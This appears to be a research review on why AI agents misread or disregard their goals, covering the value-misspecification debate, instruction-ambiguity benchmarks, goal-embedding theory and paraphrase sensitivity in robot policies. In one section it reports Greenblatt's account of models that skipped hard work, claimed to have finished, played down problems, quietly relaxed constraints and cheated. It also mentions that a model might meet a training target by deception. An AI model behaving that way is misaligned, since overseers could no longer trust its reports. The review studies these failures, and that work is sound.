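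They also disagree about whether correcting an agent fixes the cause of its error. Rewording an instruction may get the right result once without changing how the agent reads the next one. Jeremy Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, doubts that retraining solves this. He compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake. They can fix every leak they find there and still not know whether the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Training against a bad behavior makes that behavior go away, but developers can't tell whether they have removed its cause or taught the model to pass the test. Gillen grants that each fix improves the odds somewhat, but expects developers to run out of visible problems before they reach the most important ones. Herd largely agreed, but still expected real help from AIs of roughly human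 ability that behave as if they are aligned.

Finally, they disagree about whether misreading persists as models improve. A better model should know more about what people mean and predict the results of its plans more accurately, which would make Herd's checks more useful. But it will also receive longer and more open-ended tasks, in situations further from its training, and will be better able to carry out a wrong reading. *Intent alignment seems incoherent* predicts that what an AI wants to do will diverge from what its developers want by the time it surpasses the best human researchers at AI alignment.

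## The view that misreading fades as models understand more

On one optimistic view, misreading is a failure of understanding, and it will fade as models learn more about language, the world and the people they work for. A robot that takes "mug" to mean "cup", for example, only needs to learn more about mugs and cups. If this is right, ordinary progress will fix most misread goals and developers won't need a special method for preventing them.

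### Trying and knowing

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano draws the distinction behind this view in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). He calls an AI aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants, even if it is wrong about what that is. Suppose an assistant buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to do what the operator wanted, and apples were its best guess.

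An assistant that tries to do what its operator wants gets better at it as it learns more. If it knew everything about its operator, it would rarely buy the wrong fruit, and it would judge better when to stop and ask. Christiano's definition of alignment excludes mistakes about what the operator wants, partly because he thinks they are much less urgent than getting the AI to try in the first place.

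The optimistic view therefore assumes that the system is already trying to do what its operator wants. Christiano says that knowledge makes an assistant better at its job but not more aligned, so his distinction gives no reason to think that a system will start trying once it knows enough. The robot arm described earlier grasps each scene's usual object whatever the instruction, and not because it has a false belief about what its owner wants. Teaching it more about mugs would change nothing, because what it knows about them has no effect on what it grasps.

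### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

Matthew Barnett argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models had already made part of the problem look easier than earlier warnings implied. Many of those warnings came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long studied the dangers of advanced AI. Barnett cites a 2017 talk by MIRI's Nate Soares about the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at such tasks, because GPT-4 generally did what he intended rather than what he literally said.

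Barnett says MIRI thought it would be hard to write down a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person can. He does not accuse MIRI of thinking that advanced AI would fail to understand human values. An AI that merely understood those values wouldn't supply this function, since it might lie or stay silent. But GPT-4 gave reasonable judgments in plain text when people asked for them, and Barnett expected that developers could use a later model as the function. He grants that they would still have to get an AI to care about the function's output.

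### The genie that knows but doesn't care

Barnett discusses *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. It imagines an Outcome Pump, a time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. Your mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't accept instructions in English, so you give it her photograph and ask for her distance from the center of the building to increase. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls out of a window and breaks her neck. Each added restriction still allows other disasters, and Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes the wisher's entire morality.

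Barnett and others read the essay as part of an argument that it would be hard to tell an AI what we want. Yudkowsky replied in 2024 that critics had misunderstood it. He says the story is about how much information has to get into whatever a system steers toward, and that it can't be about an AI that fails to understand people, because the Outcome Pump has no mind. He uses 13,333 bits as an illustration and says that anything between a hundred and a billion would pose about the same problem. In his view, a superintelligence would obviously have this information among its beliefs, and a model needs only beliefs to predict what people would say about the burning building. The hard part, he argues, is getting the information into the system's preferences.

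Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had summed this up in the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care. In a passage that Barnett quotes, Bensinger considers telling an early AI to replace its values with better ones once it is smart enough to understand them. Programmers would have to write this instruction in code too, and "there's no ghost in the machine" to work out what they meant. The AI could later understand their mistake perfectly and still act on what they wrote. Barnett points out that this genie follows its stated objective too exactly. It has a misspecified goal, meaning that the goal's wording, read competently, doesn't match what its giver wanted.

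Several people replied to Yudkowsky that language models trained to follow instructions both know what people mean and do it. One acknowledged exceptions, such as models that wrote a rhyming poem when asked for one that didn't rhyme, though they may have understood the request. Another argued that it was good news that AI came to understand human wishes before it became dangerously capable. The old fear was that AI would become dangerous before it understood those wishes well enough for anyone to train it to care about them. Developers can now do that training, although a model might meet the training target by deception.

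Bensinger answered that a model's grasp of language is a reason for optimism only if someone has a concrete way to use it. A commenter in the same thread compared code that asks GPT-4 what is good to code that dials a random number and asks whoever picks up. Other commenters thought this unfair because a language model built into an AI would share the AI's context and train of thought, unlike a stranger on the phone.

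Part of the dispute concerns systems that don't exist yet. One critic asked Yudkowsky to say at what level of ability AI systems would start misinterpreting instructions, since otherwise no amount of good behavior by current models could count against his theory. Another asked how anyone could tell that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. Both questions are fair, but neither shows that future systems will keep behaving well.

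For misread goals, the useful point is one that both sides accept, which is that a capable model will usually be able to tell what an instruction means. Let k be the fraction of instructions that a model could explain correctly if asked, and u the fraction of those on which its actions fit the explanation. If it fails on all the others, its error rate is

1 − ku

If k rises from 0.9 to 0.999 while u stays at 0.95, errors fall from 14.5% to 5.1%, and further gains in k can't bring them below 5%. The optimistic view is right about this drop, but it also requires a reason to expect u to rise.

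### What models infer from incomplete instructions

Models that can infer missing details can still misread a speaker who is always literal. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) had three models and a group of people follow building instructions from two speakers. One left out details that the context made clear, while the other, Literal Lisa, meant only what she said. With complete instructions, every model averaged above 95% accuracy. With incomplete ones, all three made the expected inferences without examples or hints. But they kept leaning toward the contextually plausible reading with Lisa, for whom it was often wrong, and also began making some erratic moves. They gave lower confidence ratings for incomplete instructions, especially Lisa's, so there was some sign of possible error. They misread her because they relied on general knowledge of how people talk instead of learning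 how she talks.

Longer tasks are harder. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 74 web browser tasks. Each model received the original instruction and four versions in which another language model played a user, such as a retired person or a busy manager, and made the request in that user's words. The agent could ask this simulated user questions. The average share of requirements met fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the users' versions.

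Only a minority of this drop comes from failing to guess something the user left unsaid. Li and colleagues examined the 1,230 cases in which a model scored lower on a user's version than on the original. In 17.1% of them, the only lost requirements were ones the user had never mentioned. In another 11.2%, the agent stopped because the user had asked for a draft or a chance to review, which the scoring counted as failure. In 59.9%, the agent worked on what the user had mentioned but got at least one requirement wrong. Some of these may be misreadings, but an agent can also understand a requirement and then lose track of it or fail to carry it out. Li and colleagues think the main difficulty is carrying what the user said through a long series of actions.

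In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed information more systematically. They wrote one complete version and six incomplete versions of each of 48 computer tasks. In the incomplete versions, the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. For example, one version of a file-counting task identifies the file but not the output to produce. They ran five models in four harnesses (the software that feeds a model its context and runs its tools), for 20,160 runs. An agent succeeded if it finished the intended task and kept to all the intended constraints.

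| Version of the task | Finished | Kept to constraints | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

The last row is less alarming than it looks, because the scoring enforced rules that nobody had told the agents about. However intelligent an agent is, it can't deduce an arbitrary company rule from a request that omits it, so agents that broke such a rule didn't misread anything. But they could have asked whether they were allowed to open a particular file, and they usually didn't.

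### How often agents ask

An agent that gets a vague request can ask about it, state an assumption and go ahead, or answer as if nothing were missing. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts the responses of AI research assistants into these three types. The third is the worst for the checks Herd proposes, because the operator gets no sign that the agent guessed.

In the incomplete versions of the *AM-Bench* tasks, agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in only 8.5% to 10.7% with the other three. The rate varied more between harnesses than between models. Nobody answered the questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of an answer by crediting each run in which the agent asked a question with the same system's average result on the complete task. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to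 3.2% when the constraints were missing, because agents rarely asked about constraints.

Agents that do ask often ask about the wrong thing. In Li and colleagues' main experiment, agents asked 609 questions, fewer than one for every four runs, and only 24% concerned a requirement the user had left out. When the researchers forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its score on the users' requests fell from 0.434 to 0.421. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) gave agents partial or contradictory tasks and a way to ask about them. In some of the failures it inspected, agents chose the wrong box without asking for the missing sorting rule.

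Developers can train agents to ask more clarifying questions. *CLEAT* (2026) describes an agent trained this way that asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions in one test set. Across both vague and complete instructions, it judged correctly whether clarification was needed 83.95% of the time. Getting an agent to ask useful questions is harder than getting it to ask often. *Asking What Matters* (2026), on software engineering, notes that a useful question must concern something that affects the result and be one the user can answer.

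Models that do better on complete instructions don't reliably do better on incomplete ones. In *AM-Bench*, two versions of GPT-5.6 had the highest success rates on complete tasks but the lowest of five models on incomplete ones. DeepSeek's smaller Flash model beat its Pro model on the incomplete tasks, 24.8% to 19.5%. The nine models in *PersonaCUABench* lost between 28% and 45% of their scores when users phrased the requests. The oldest, MiniMax M3, lost the most, but Grok 4.6, the fourth oldest, lost the least, and the much newer GPT-6 Astra lost 36%. These experiments compare recent models from different companies, so they can't show how much models have improved since GPT-4. They do suggest that finishing tasks and noticing what instructions leave out are partly separate skills.

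### Tasks that models understand but leave undone

Ryan Greenblatt argued in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026) that current models often fail to do what a reasonable reading of their instructions requires. He had mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on long, difficult tasks with little supervision. They often skipped the harder parts, said they had finished and played down the problems. On very hard tasks they also cheated without making this clear in their reports.

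Most of these cases don't look like misreadings. Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different style of code, called async, so that users could interrupt it at various points. The model wrote async versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones, and it added no interruptions. The existing tests still passed because nothing they tested had changed. When Greenblatt asked whether it had really made the conversion, it said it hadn't. A model that had misread the task would have said yes. In this report's terms, the model disregarded the goal, meaning that it could represent the goal correctly but didn't act on it.

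The admission is limited evidence of what the model knew while it was working, because Greenblatt's question prompted it to compare its work with the instruction, which it may not have done before. Greenblatt isn't sure whether the knowledge was readily available to it earlier. But the answer shows that the model could understand the instruction, so it isn't clear that a better understanding of instructions would have helped.

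Some of Greenblatt's other cases seem to be only partly misreadings. When a hard task had vague or complicated constraints, the models very often relaxed them. He attributes this partly to not understanding the constraints and partly to not checking whether the change was reasonable, perhaps because training had not penalized such shortcuts. In the clearest misreading, which he calls minor, a model asked to look for issues sometimes took the request as a hint that there was one, and once it repeatedly asked him where the issue was. He admits that his wording was confusing.

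Greenblatt's evidence is one expert's experience with unusually demanding work, and Anthropic has since released newer models. He gave about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about 45% that they would almost disappear, on tasks equally hard relative to what the models could do. But he thought similar behavior would very likely persist on tasks where even experts disagree about whether the work is good. He suspects that training rewarded models for looking successful on work that was hard to grade. If so, a more capable model could get better both at understanding its instructions and at looking successful.

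### Which misreadings more capability should remove

More capable agents should stop making errors that come from not knowing what words mean, how the world works or what people usually want, as long as they use this knowledge when they act. A current language model would probably not ask "What's 6?", as Gopher did, and it wouldn't need a rule against blowing up the building. More capable agents should also read many ambiguous requests correctly, because the context usually favors one reading and a model that knows more can tell which.

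Better understanding need not remove a misreading that training rewarded. If "grasp the usual object" and "do whatever will count as success" both earn full reward throughout training, a network can understand the instruction better and still act on either. Greater capability also cannot supply facts that the operator never gave. The agent then has to notice the gap and ask, which current agents seldom do unless their developers train or set them up for it. Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, argues that a superintelligent AI would be difficult to instruct sensibly, whether or not it wanted to obey. Its operators might then have trouble saying what they want even to an agent that understood instructions perfectly.

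## When a goal embedding loses or distorts the goal

An agent's later layers receive the goal only as an embedding, so the goal encoder is a natural place to look for misreadings. If the encoder discards a part of the goal that the agent needs, knowing more about the world doesn't help. Researchers have tested this in simulated mazes and with simulated robots, mostly using target states rather than sentences as goals.

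### Two goals with the same embedding

Suppose an agent on a number line can step left or right, and loses one point per step until it reaches its goal. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon et al.) uses this example to compare two embeddings. One keeps the signed difference s − g, where s is the agent's position and g is the goal, and the other keeps only the distance |s − g|.

Either embedding is enough to predict the value, which is the best total reward the agent can still get:

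V*(s, g) = −(1 − γ^|s−g|) / (1 − γ)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The value depends on the goal only through the distance. For an agent at 5, the distance is 1 whether the goal is 4 or 6, but the agent should step left for 4 and right for 6. The policy receives the same input for both goals, so it can't reliably step the right way. A policy with memory could detect that the distance had grown and turn around, but a standard policy receives only the current state and the embedding.

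Some methods do train their encoders to predict value. In HIQL, one policy chooses a nearby subgoal and another chooses the movements to reach it. The encoder is trained as part of the value function, and the first policy passes subgoals to the second as embeddings.

To see how much such an embedding can cost, let S be the state, G the goal, A the action an optimal policy would take, and Z = φ(S, G) the embedding, which here can depend on the state too. P is the true probability distribution of these quantities, and π is the learned policy. Hyeon and colleagues measure the policy's error as

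R = E[ D_KL( P(A | S, G) ‖ π(A | S, Z) ) ]

E is an average over states and goals. D_KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) over outcomes drawn from p, and it is zero only if the two distributions match. Now bring in P(A | S, Z), the best prediction of the action that anyone could make from the state and the embedding. It splits the logarithm in two:

log [P(A | S, G) / π(A | S, Z)] = log [P(A | S, Z) / π(A | S, Z)] + log [P(A | S, G) / P(A | S, Z)]

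Averaging both sides gives

R = E[ D_KL( P(A | S, Z) ‖ π(A | S, Z) ) ] + I(A; G | S, Z)

The first term is the modeling error, which more data or better training can reduce. The second is how much additional information the goal gives about the right action once the state and the embedding are known. Improving the policy can't reduce this term, because G itself is not an input to the policy. An embedding is action-sufficient if I(A; G | S, Z) = 0.

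On the number line, if the agent is at 5 and the goals 4 and 6 are equally likely, the missing information is one bit when the embedding is the distance and zero when it is the signed difference. More generally, if an embedding predicts the value V perfectly, the missing information is I(A; G | S, V) − I(A; Z | S, V). The first term is how much the goal reveals about the action once the state and value are known, and the second is how much the embedding reveals under the same conditions.

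Training the encoder together with the policy, as the paper proposes, limits how much information about the goal is lost. Hyeon and colleagues prove that the missing information is then no larger than the gap between the training loss and its lowest possible value. But the bound applies to the average over the training distribution, so an embedding that loses 0.01 bits on average could still lose a whole bit on 1% of state-goal pairs. The bound also doesn't cover goals from outside that distribution.

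### Results with simulated robot arms

Hyeon and colleagues first tested the idea in a 4 × 4 grid with a red and a blue cube, small enough to compute every quantity exactly. They compared many embeddings and found that success depended much more on how much action information an embedding lost than on how well it predicted value. Embeddings that kept directions but dropped distances tended to do well.

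They then turned to OGBench, a set of simulated tasks that agents learn from fixed recordings. In a version of HIQL, they replaced the value-trained embedding with one trained alongside the policy:

| Task | Success with value-trained embedding | Success with policy-trained embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Two cubes | 26% | 42% |
| Three cubes | 16% | 41% |
| Four cubes | 1% | 28% |
| Mixed objects | 56% | 78% |
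| Cubes, seen as images | 5% | 53% |
| Mixed objects, seen as images | 23% | 53% |

The gains were smaller with noisier recordings, for example from 25% to 29% with two cubes. A simpler method without subgoals reached 69% on the two-cube task in the table, so factors other than the embedding also matter.

The value-trained version might have failed because it chose bad subgoals or because its value function was poor. To check, Hyeon and colleagues gave the movement policy exact subgoals from an optimal path. The policy still succeeded much less often with the value-trained embedding, although the value function usually ranked the states along the path correctly. This suggests that the embedding caused the failures, but they measured the missing information only in the small grid. In the robot tasks, some of the gap could be modeling error, because an embedding can contain the right information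 in a form that is hard to learn from.

Keeping the whole goal doesn't solve the problem. When the policies used the raw subgoal, which loses nothing, they succeeded only 27% of the time with two cubes and 23% with three. Hyeon and colleagues attribute this to the subgoal policy having to predict many details that don't matter. *Dual Goal Representations* also requires an embedding to discard information irrelevant to reaching the goal, a property it calls noise invariance.

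Irrelevant details can also mislead the policy. *Attacca* (2026) studies agents that receive a picture of their target. The picture usually comes from the same simulated world as the demonstration, so a policy can use the background as a shortcut, even if a mask marks the target. The researchers instead paired each demonstration with a picture of the same kind of target in a different world, and performance improved across goal backgrounds.

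### Goals missing from training

An encoder that handles every state in its training data correctly can still badly misrepresent a new one. *Dueling World Models* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case in an appendix. The agent moves through four rooms on a 13 × 13 grid. A learned model predicts how each action will change the embedding of the agent's situation, and a planner looks for actions whose predicted result matches the embedding of the goal.

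The recorded episodes ended as soon as the agent touched the goal, so none of the 200,000 recorded steps started there. The agent's position, when decoded from the embedding, was off by 10.5 cells at the goal and by about 0.005 cells everywhere else. The planner's success rate was 0.00. Yet the model looked perfect at predicting what would happen next and at encoding positions, because those checks used only states like the ones in training. When the researchers let the data-collecting agent walk through the goal, the success rate rose to 1.00 in every training run, and the scores on the other checks didn't change.

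Agents that choose their own practice goals can get stuck with such gaps. In *Imagine Beyond!*, Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025) studied agents that train an encoder on the images they see, then practice reaching goals drawn from its embedding space. The encoder trains mostly on places the agent often visits, so most practice goals come from those places too. With an older method of this kind, the share of the environment the agent could reach leveled off early. Giving underrepresented states more weight in the encoder's training let the agent reach much more of the environment.

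A goal can also be unfamiliar because it doesn't fit the current scene. *DynaGuide* (2025) tested a goal-conditioned policy with goal images chosen not to match the scene, and the policy succeeded less than 10% of the time on average. The paper's method did 5.4 times better. It keeps the goal out of the policy and uses a separate model of outcomes to steer the policy's movements, so each part still receives familiar inputs.

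Agents can struggle with unseen goals even when they receive the goal as plain coordinates, with no goal encoder that could lose information. In *What is Essential for Unseen Goal Generalization of Offline Goal-conditioned RL?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested agents on 26 simulated manipulation tasks. In 17 of them, the goal or the starting position was outside the range of the training data, for example on the other side of the table. The best method's average success rate fell from 91.2% on the familiar tasks to 70.9% on the unfamiliar ones. The rate for another method, GoFAR, fell from 83.3% to 40.5%.

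Agents trained on the same recordings treated a new goal differently. In one task, agents learned to lift an object to low positions and then had to lift it to high ones. Yang and colleagues' best method and GoFAR both succeeded at least 95% of the time on low positions, but on high ones Yang and colleagues' method scored 78.3% and GoFAR scored 7.6%.

A simpler experiment in the same paper used a point moving on a plane. The training paths and goals lay mostly in the upper half of a circle, and the test goals lay all the way around it. The right rule is to move toward the goal, and an agent that imitated clean demonstrations learned it. An agent trained on clean demonstrations with CQL+HER, a method that is cautious about actions the training data doesn't support, stayed in the upper half even when the goal was in the lower half. The policy received the goal's exact coordinates, so the failure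 came from how it had learned to use them.

### Values that leak through walls

An agent can also know exactly where its goal is but misjudge how far it has to travel. *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Kang, Kim and Oh, 2026) plots the values that GCIVL, a common method, learned in a maze. GCIVL gave high values to places that were near the goal in a straight line, even when a wall made the actual route long.

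Kang and colleagues then checked whether the training method or the type of network caused the leaking. GCIVL used an ordinary network, while another method, QRL, whose values didn't leak, used one built to behave like a measure of distance. Giving GCIVL the distance-like network reduced the leaking, and giving QRL the ordinary network made its training unstable. QRL's advantage therefore came from its network, whose built-in tendencies determined how values spread to places that the recordings didn't connect directly.

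But a network that suits mazes may not suit other tasks. The distance-like network tended to make GCIVL worse at robotic manipulation, and QRL almost never succeeded there. Kang and colleagues' own design has separate encoders for the state and the goal, and sets the value to minus the distance between the two embeddings:

V(s, g) = −‖φ_S(s) − φ_G(g)‖

The full method, which also uses subgoals and a term that smooths the values, had the best score on 20 of 22 datasets. In the largest mazes it succeeded 85% of the time on average, while GCIVL never succeeded. The embeddings don't account for all of the improvement, because the smoothing term alone raised success in one of the giant mazes from 35% to 95%.

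### Exact, corrupted and random embeddings

The main evidence against blaming the encoder comes from Sakib and colleagues, who tested how much better an agent would act with a perfect goal embedding. They used the embedding from *Dual Goal Representations*, which in practice describes a goal by the travel times to it from a set of landmarks. An agent normally learns these times from recordings, but in a maze the researchers could calculate the shortest routes exactly. They replaced the learned embedding with the exact one and changed nothing else.

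This made little consistent difference. In six of nine comparisons, the two embeddings were statistically indistinguishable. The exact embedding did better in two of the others, by 6.4 and 19.5 percentage points, and worse in the third, by 8.2 points. Across the five tasks that used GCIVL, average success was 48% with the exact embedding and 51% with the learned one.

Sakib and colleagues then corrupted the exact embedding. In one test, they added noise only to the longest distances, until the embedding ranked distant goals roughly in reverse order. In a large maze with a simulated four-legged robot, success fell by 6.4 points with GCIVL and 5.1 points with a second algorithm, CRL. Across the 16 corrupted versions they tried in that maze, success never changed by more than 7.6 points, and no change was statistically distinguishable from zero.

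Finally, they gave each maze cell a list of random numbers as its goal embedding, which carried no information about distance. GCIVL succeeded 31.9% of the time with random embeddings, 30.0% with exact ones and 32.2% with learned ones.

Encoding the agent's own position made a much larger difference. Attaching the same kind of random code to the agent's current cell gave a success rate 39.6 points higher than attaching it to the goal. A more practical version, which adds sines and cosines of the agent's coordinates to its observations, raised success from 32% to 84%. Even with the goal given as raw coordinates, the same change raised success from 15.7% to 71.0%. The learned goal embedding added another 12.9 points, so it was still useful.

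Sakib and colleagues don't know exactly why position codes help so much. The codes may reduce the kind of leaking that Kang and colleagues saw, since two cells on either side of a wall have almost the same coordinates but can have quite different codes. This can't be the whole explanation, because the sines and cosines worked best at long wavelengths, which give nearby positions similar codes.

A more accurate goal embedding did help once the rest of the network could use it, which complicates the conclusion that goal embeddings hardly matter. Sakib and colleagues first joined the state and the embedding into one list, then tried letting the state determine which parts of the embedding the network attended to. This change raised success with the exact embedding from 30.0% to 63.2%, but raised success with the learned embedding only from 32.2% to 36.1%.

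### How both findings can hold

Hyeon and colleagues found that replacing the embedding could raise success from 5% to 53%, while Sakib and colleagues filled it with random numbers and saw almost no change. The two experiments damaged the embedding in different ways. The distance embedding on the number line gives 4 and 6 the same code, so the policy can't tell them apart. Sakib and colleagues' random embedding is more like calling 4 "blue" and 6 "green". The names don't show where the goals are, but a policy can learn from experience that at 5, "green" means step right.

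As Sakib and colleagues point out, any embedding that identifies the goal cell in a fixed maze contains all the information about distances to it. Their exact, noisy and random embeddings all do this, so I(A; G | S, Z) should be close to zero for each. The three embeddings arrange the information differently but leave it recoverable, whereas Hyeon and colleagues' theory is about information that the embedding has lost.

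Arrangement should matter more for goals that never came up in training. A policy that has learned what "blue" and "green" mean can't work out what "purple" means, but one that receives s − g may well handle a new goal. The random embeddings worked in mazes where the agents had plenty of recorded goals to learn from, so their success there isn't evidence that arrangement is unimportant for a goal like the one missing from Li, Fei and colleagues' recordings.

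The tasks also differ. Sakib and colleagues corrupted goal embeddings only in mazes, where two coordinates give the agent's position, while the largest gains from Hyeon and colleagues' embedding came in tasks with several objects. The attention mechanism that helped so much in the large maze slightly reduced performance when a robot arm had to move a single cube.

A better embedding may also fail to help because the policy has learned to give the goal little weight. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, trace this to hindsight relabeling with distant goals. Suppose a robot moves three objects to new places, and its recordings show every order equally often. The final arrangement then gives no information about which object to move first, while a picture of the scene after one move identifies that object, providing log₂ 3, or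 about 1.6, bits of information. Zhou and colleagues prove that the later of two future states in a recording never gives more information about the current action than the earlier one, if each recorded action and its effects depend only on the current state.

When any of the three objects is a good one to start with, a policy can ignore the goal without doing worse. But this insensitivity carries over to situations where only one choice is right. Zhou and colleagues trained policies on goals at various distances, then tested them all on nearby subgoals from a perfect planner. Policies that learned by imitation did much worse if their training goals had been farther away. Reinforcement learning reduced this effect, though how much depended on the method.

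The researchers also measured how much a small change in the goal or the state changed the chosen action. Training on distant goals made the policy less sensitive to the goal and more sensitive to the state. To test whether this shift caused the failures, they trained policies on distant goals and made them match how strongly a policy trained on nearby goals responded to its inputs. This improved performance across a suite of 16 environments, especially in tasks with several objects.

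In Hyeon and colleagues' equation, this kind of failure counts as modeling error, because the goal reaches the policy but the policy doesn't use it properly. Some robots also fail to use instructions properly after encoding them correctly. This kind of failure could also help explain why Sakib and colleagues saw so little benefit from exact embeddings, though neither paper tested this.

### Wrong goals and plain incompetence

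A low success rate doesn't show whether an agent competently pursued the wrong goal or just failed. To tell these cases apart, Abdel Sadek and colleagues also measured how well agents did on levels where the true goal and the stand-in agree, and how well they achieved the stand-in on levels where the goals differ. An agent with a low success rate that does well on both measures is competently pursuing the wrong goal. In their version of the keys-and-chests maze, they counted how many keys the agent carried. Agents could reach at most three chests in levels where the goals differed, so carrying more than three keys suggested that an agent put too much weight on collecting keys.

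The embedding studies mostly report how often agents reached their goals, so the agents' failures are harder to classify. The distance embedding on the number line produces plain incompetence if both goals are equally common, because the agent can only guess. But if an encoder drops the color of a cube, and 95% of training requests are for the red cube and 5% for the blue one, a policy that picks the most likely action will skillfully grasp the red cube even when someone asks for the blue one. The encoder loses only about 0.29 bits on average here, compared with one bit if the two requests were equally common, so a smaller average loss of information can go with a more consistent misreading.

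*Hyper-GoalNet* (2025), in which a network generates a new policy for each goal, reports that off-distribution goals can produce erratic policies. This is incompetence, and the leaking values in mazes probably are too, since the agent has the right destination but is wrong about the route. If the agent walked straight to the spot across the wall from its goal and stayed there, it could be described as pursuing straight-line closeness. But Kang and colleagues' value maps and success rates don't show where agents stopped.

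Li, Fei and colleagues' planner is also hard to classify. If it had taken the agent to the decoder's output cell, 10.5 cells from the real goal, it would clearly have been competently pursuing a misread goal. The paper doesn't say where the agent went. Its explanation is that no imagined plan could ever end at the goal, which sounds more like a planner with no target than one with the wrong target. The CQL+HER agent did stay in familiar territory when its goal was elsewhere, but staying in the upper half of a circle is a rather vague goal to attribute to it.

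An agent that follows the background of a goal picture is more likely to pursue the wrong goal competently. It can still find its way and handle objects, but it may look for a place that resembles the picture instead of the object in it.

The policies that give too little weight to the goal could also act competently on the wrong one. Zhou and colleagues derive a limit on how far a trained policy can move from β(a | s), the average recorded behavior in a state regardless of the goal:

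E[ D_TV(π*, β)² ] ≤ E[Δ_Q²] / (8α²) + I(A; G | S)

D_TV measures the difference between the trained policy π* and β. Δ_Q is how much the estimated value varies across the available actions, and α sets how closely training keeps the policy to the recordings. With distant goals, both terms on the right tend to shrink, and the policy has to stay close to what the recordings usually show. If the recordings show many tasks in the same scene, the agent may mix them aimlessly. If they mostly show one task, the agent will perform it well whatever goal it receives.

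## How much the wording of an instruction changes what is done

Unlike a position, which has one set of coordinates, a request can be phrased in many ways. An agent that reads its instructions correctly should act the same way however they are worded. Researchers test this by rewording an instruction and keeping everything else the same.

### What a paraphrase test measures

Recall that m(s, g) is the goal that an agent's behavior fits. If g and g′ are two sentences that ask for the same thing, a correct reading gives

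m(s, g) = m(s, g′)

in every state. In a paraphrase test the scene, the robot and the intended goal all stay fixed, so a consistent change in behavior has to come from the goal-to-behavior mapping. Giving the agent a new task is a less clean test, because it may simply lack the skill. A robot that succeeds with one wording and fails with another clearly has the skill, though its success rate alone doesn't show whether it was pursuing a wrong goal.

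The reworded instruction also has to describe the same task, which is hard to ensure. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), a test of models that score robot behavior, leaves out changes such as "orange block" to "amber block" and "place the apple" to "drop the apple", because the new word could refer to a different object or movement. Automatic checks miss many such changes. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) had one language model write paraphrases and another check them, and one of the researchers later judged that 78 of the 240 had changed the task. Excluding those 78 didn't move any of the main results beyond the original margins of error.

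### From "stove" to "hot plate"

The most detailed measurements of single words come from Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*. For a task t, they write S_t(ℓ) for the success rate under wording ℓ, ℓ_t for the standard instruction, and L_t for the set of rewordings that keep the goal. A single-edit swing is a pair of wordings in L_t that differ by one edit and have significantly different success rates. The oracle headroom is

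max S_t(ℓ) − S_t(ℓ_t), with the maximum taken over all ℓ in L_t

This is the most that better wording alone could add. The word "oracle" is a warning that nobody knows the best wording in advance.

They tested two VLAs in simulation, π0 and π0.5 (names that have nothing to do with the π that stands for a policy). Each wording got 72 attempts with π0 and 50 with π0.5. Some of the swings were enormous:

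| Policy | Better wording | Success | Worse wording | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | "switch on the stove" | 100% | "switch on the hot plate" | 2% |
| π0.5 | "fire up the stove" | 100% | "turn on the stove" | 6% |
| π0 | "purple eggplant goes on the sponge" | 69% | the same without "purple" | 8% |

Replacing "plate" with "dish" lowered π0's performance by 19 percentage points and π0.5's by 56. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised performance by 44 points, although the two words sound the same. π0's developers had already trained it on reworded instructions to reduce this kind of sensitivity.

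Specific everyday names tended to work better than general ones. For example, "pepsi" scored 39 points higher than "soda". Other effects depended on the task. Adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised performance by 61 points in one task and lowered it by 30 in another.

Chance can't explain the difference between 1 success in 50 attempts and 50 in 50, but the smaller differences are less certain. Watts and Cui compared 426 pairs of wordings for π0.5 without correcting for multiple comparisons, so they expect about 21 pairs to pass their significance test by chance. On tasks from π0.5's fine-tuning (a last round of training on a narrower set of tasks), 44% of pairs showed a significant difference of at least 18 percentage points. On other tasks only 5% did, about as many as chance alone would produce. Convoluted wording cut success from 97% to 47% on the fine-tuning tasks and made no measurable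 difference on the others. Watts and Cui suggest that π0.5 attends to language only where training has taught it to.

Some scenes were also ambiguous. When a word like "bottle" fits two objects on the same table, a failure is weak evidence of how the robot interprets instructions. The researchers removed eight of π0.5's 23 significant sets by hand for this reason, but kept sets in which the ambiguous wording did better.

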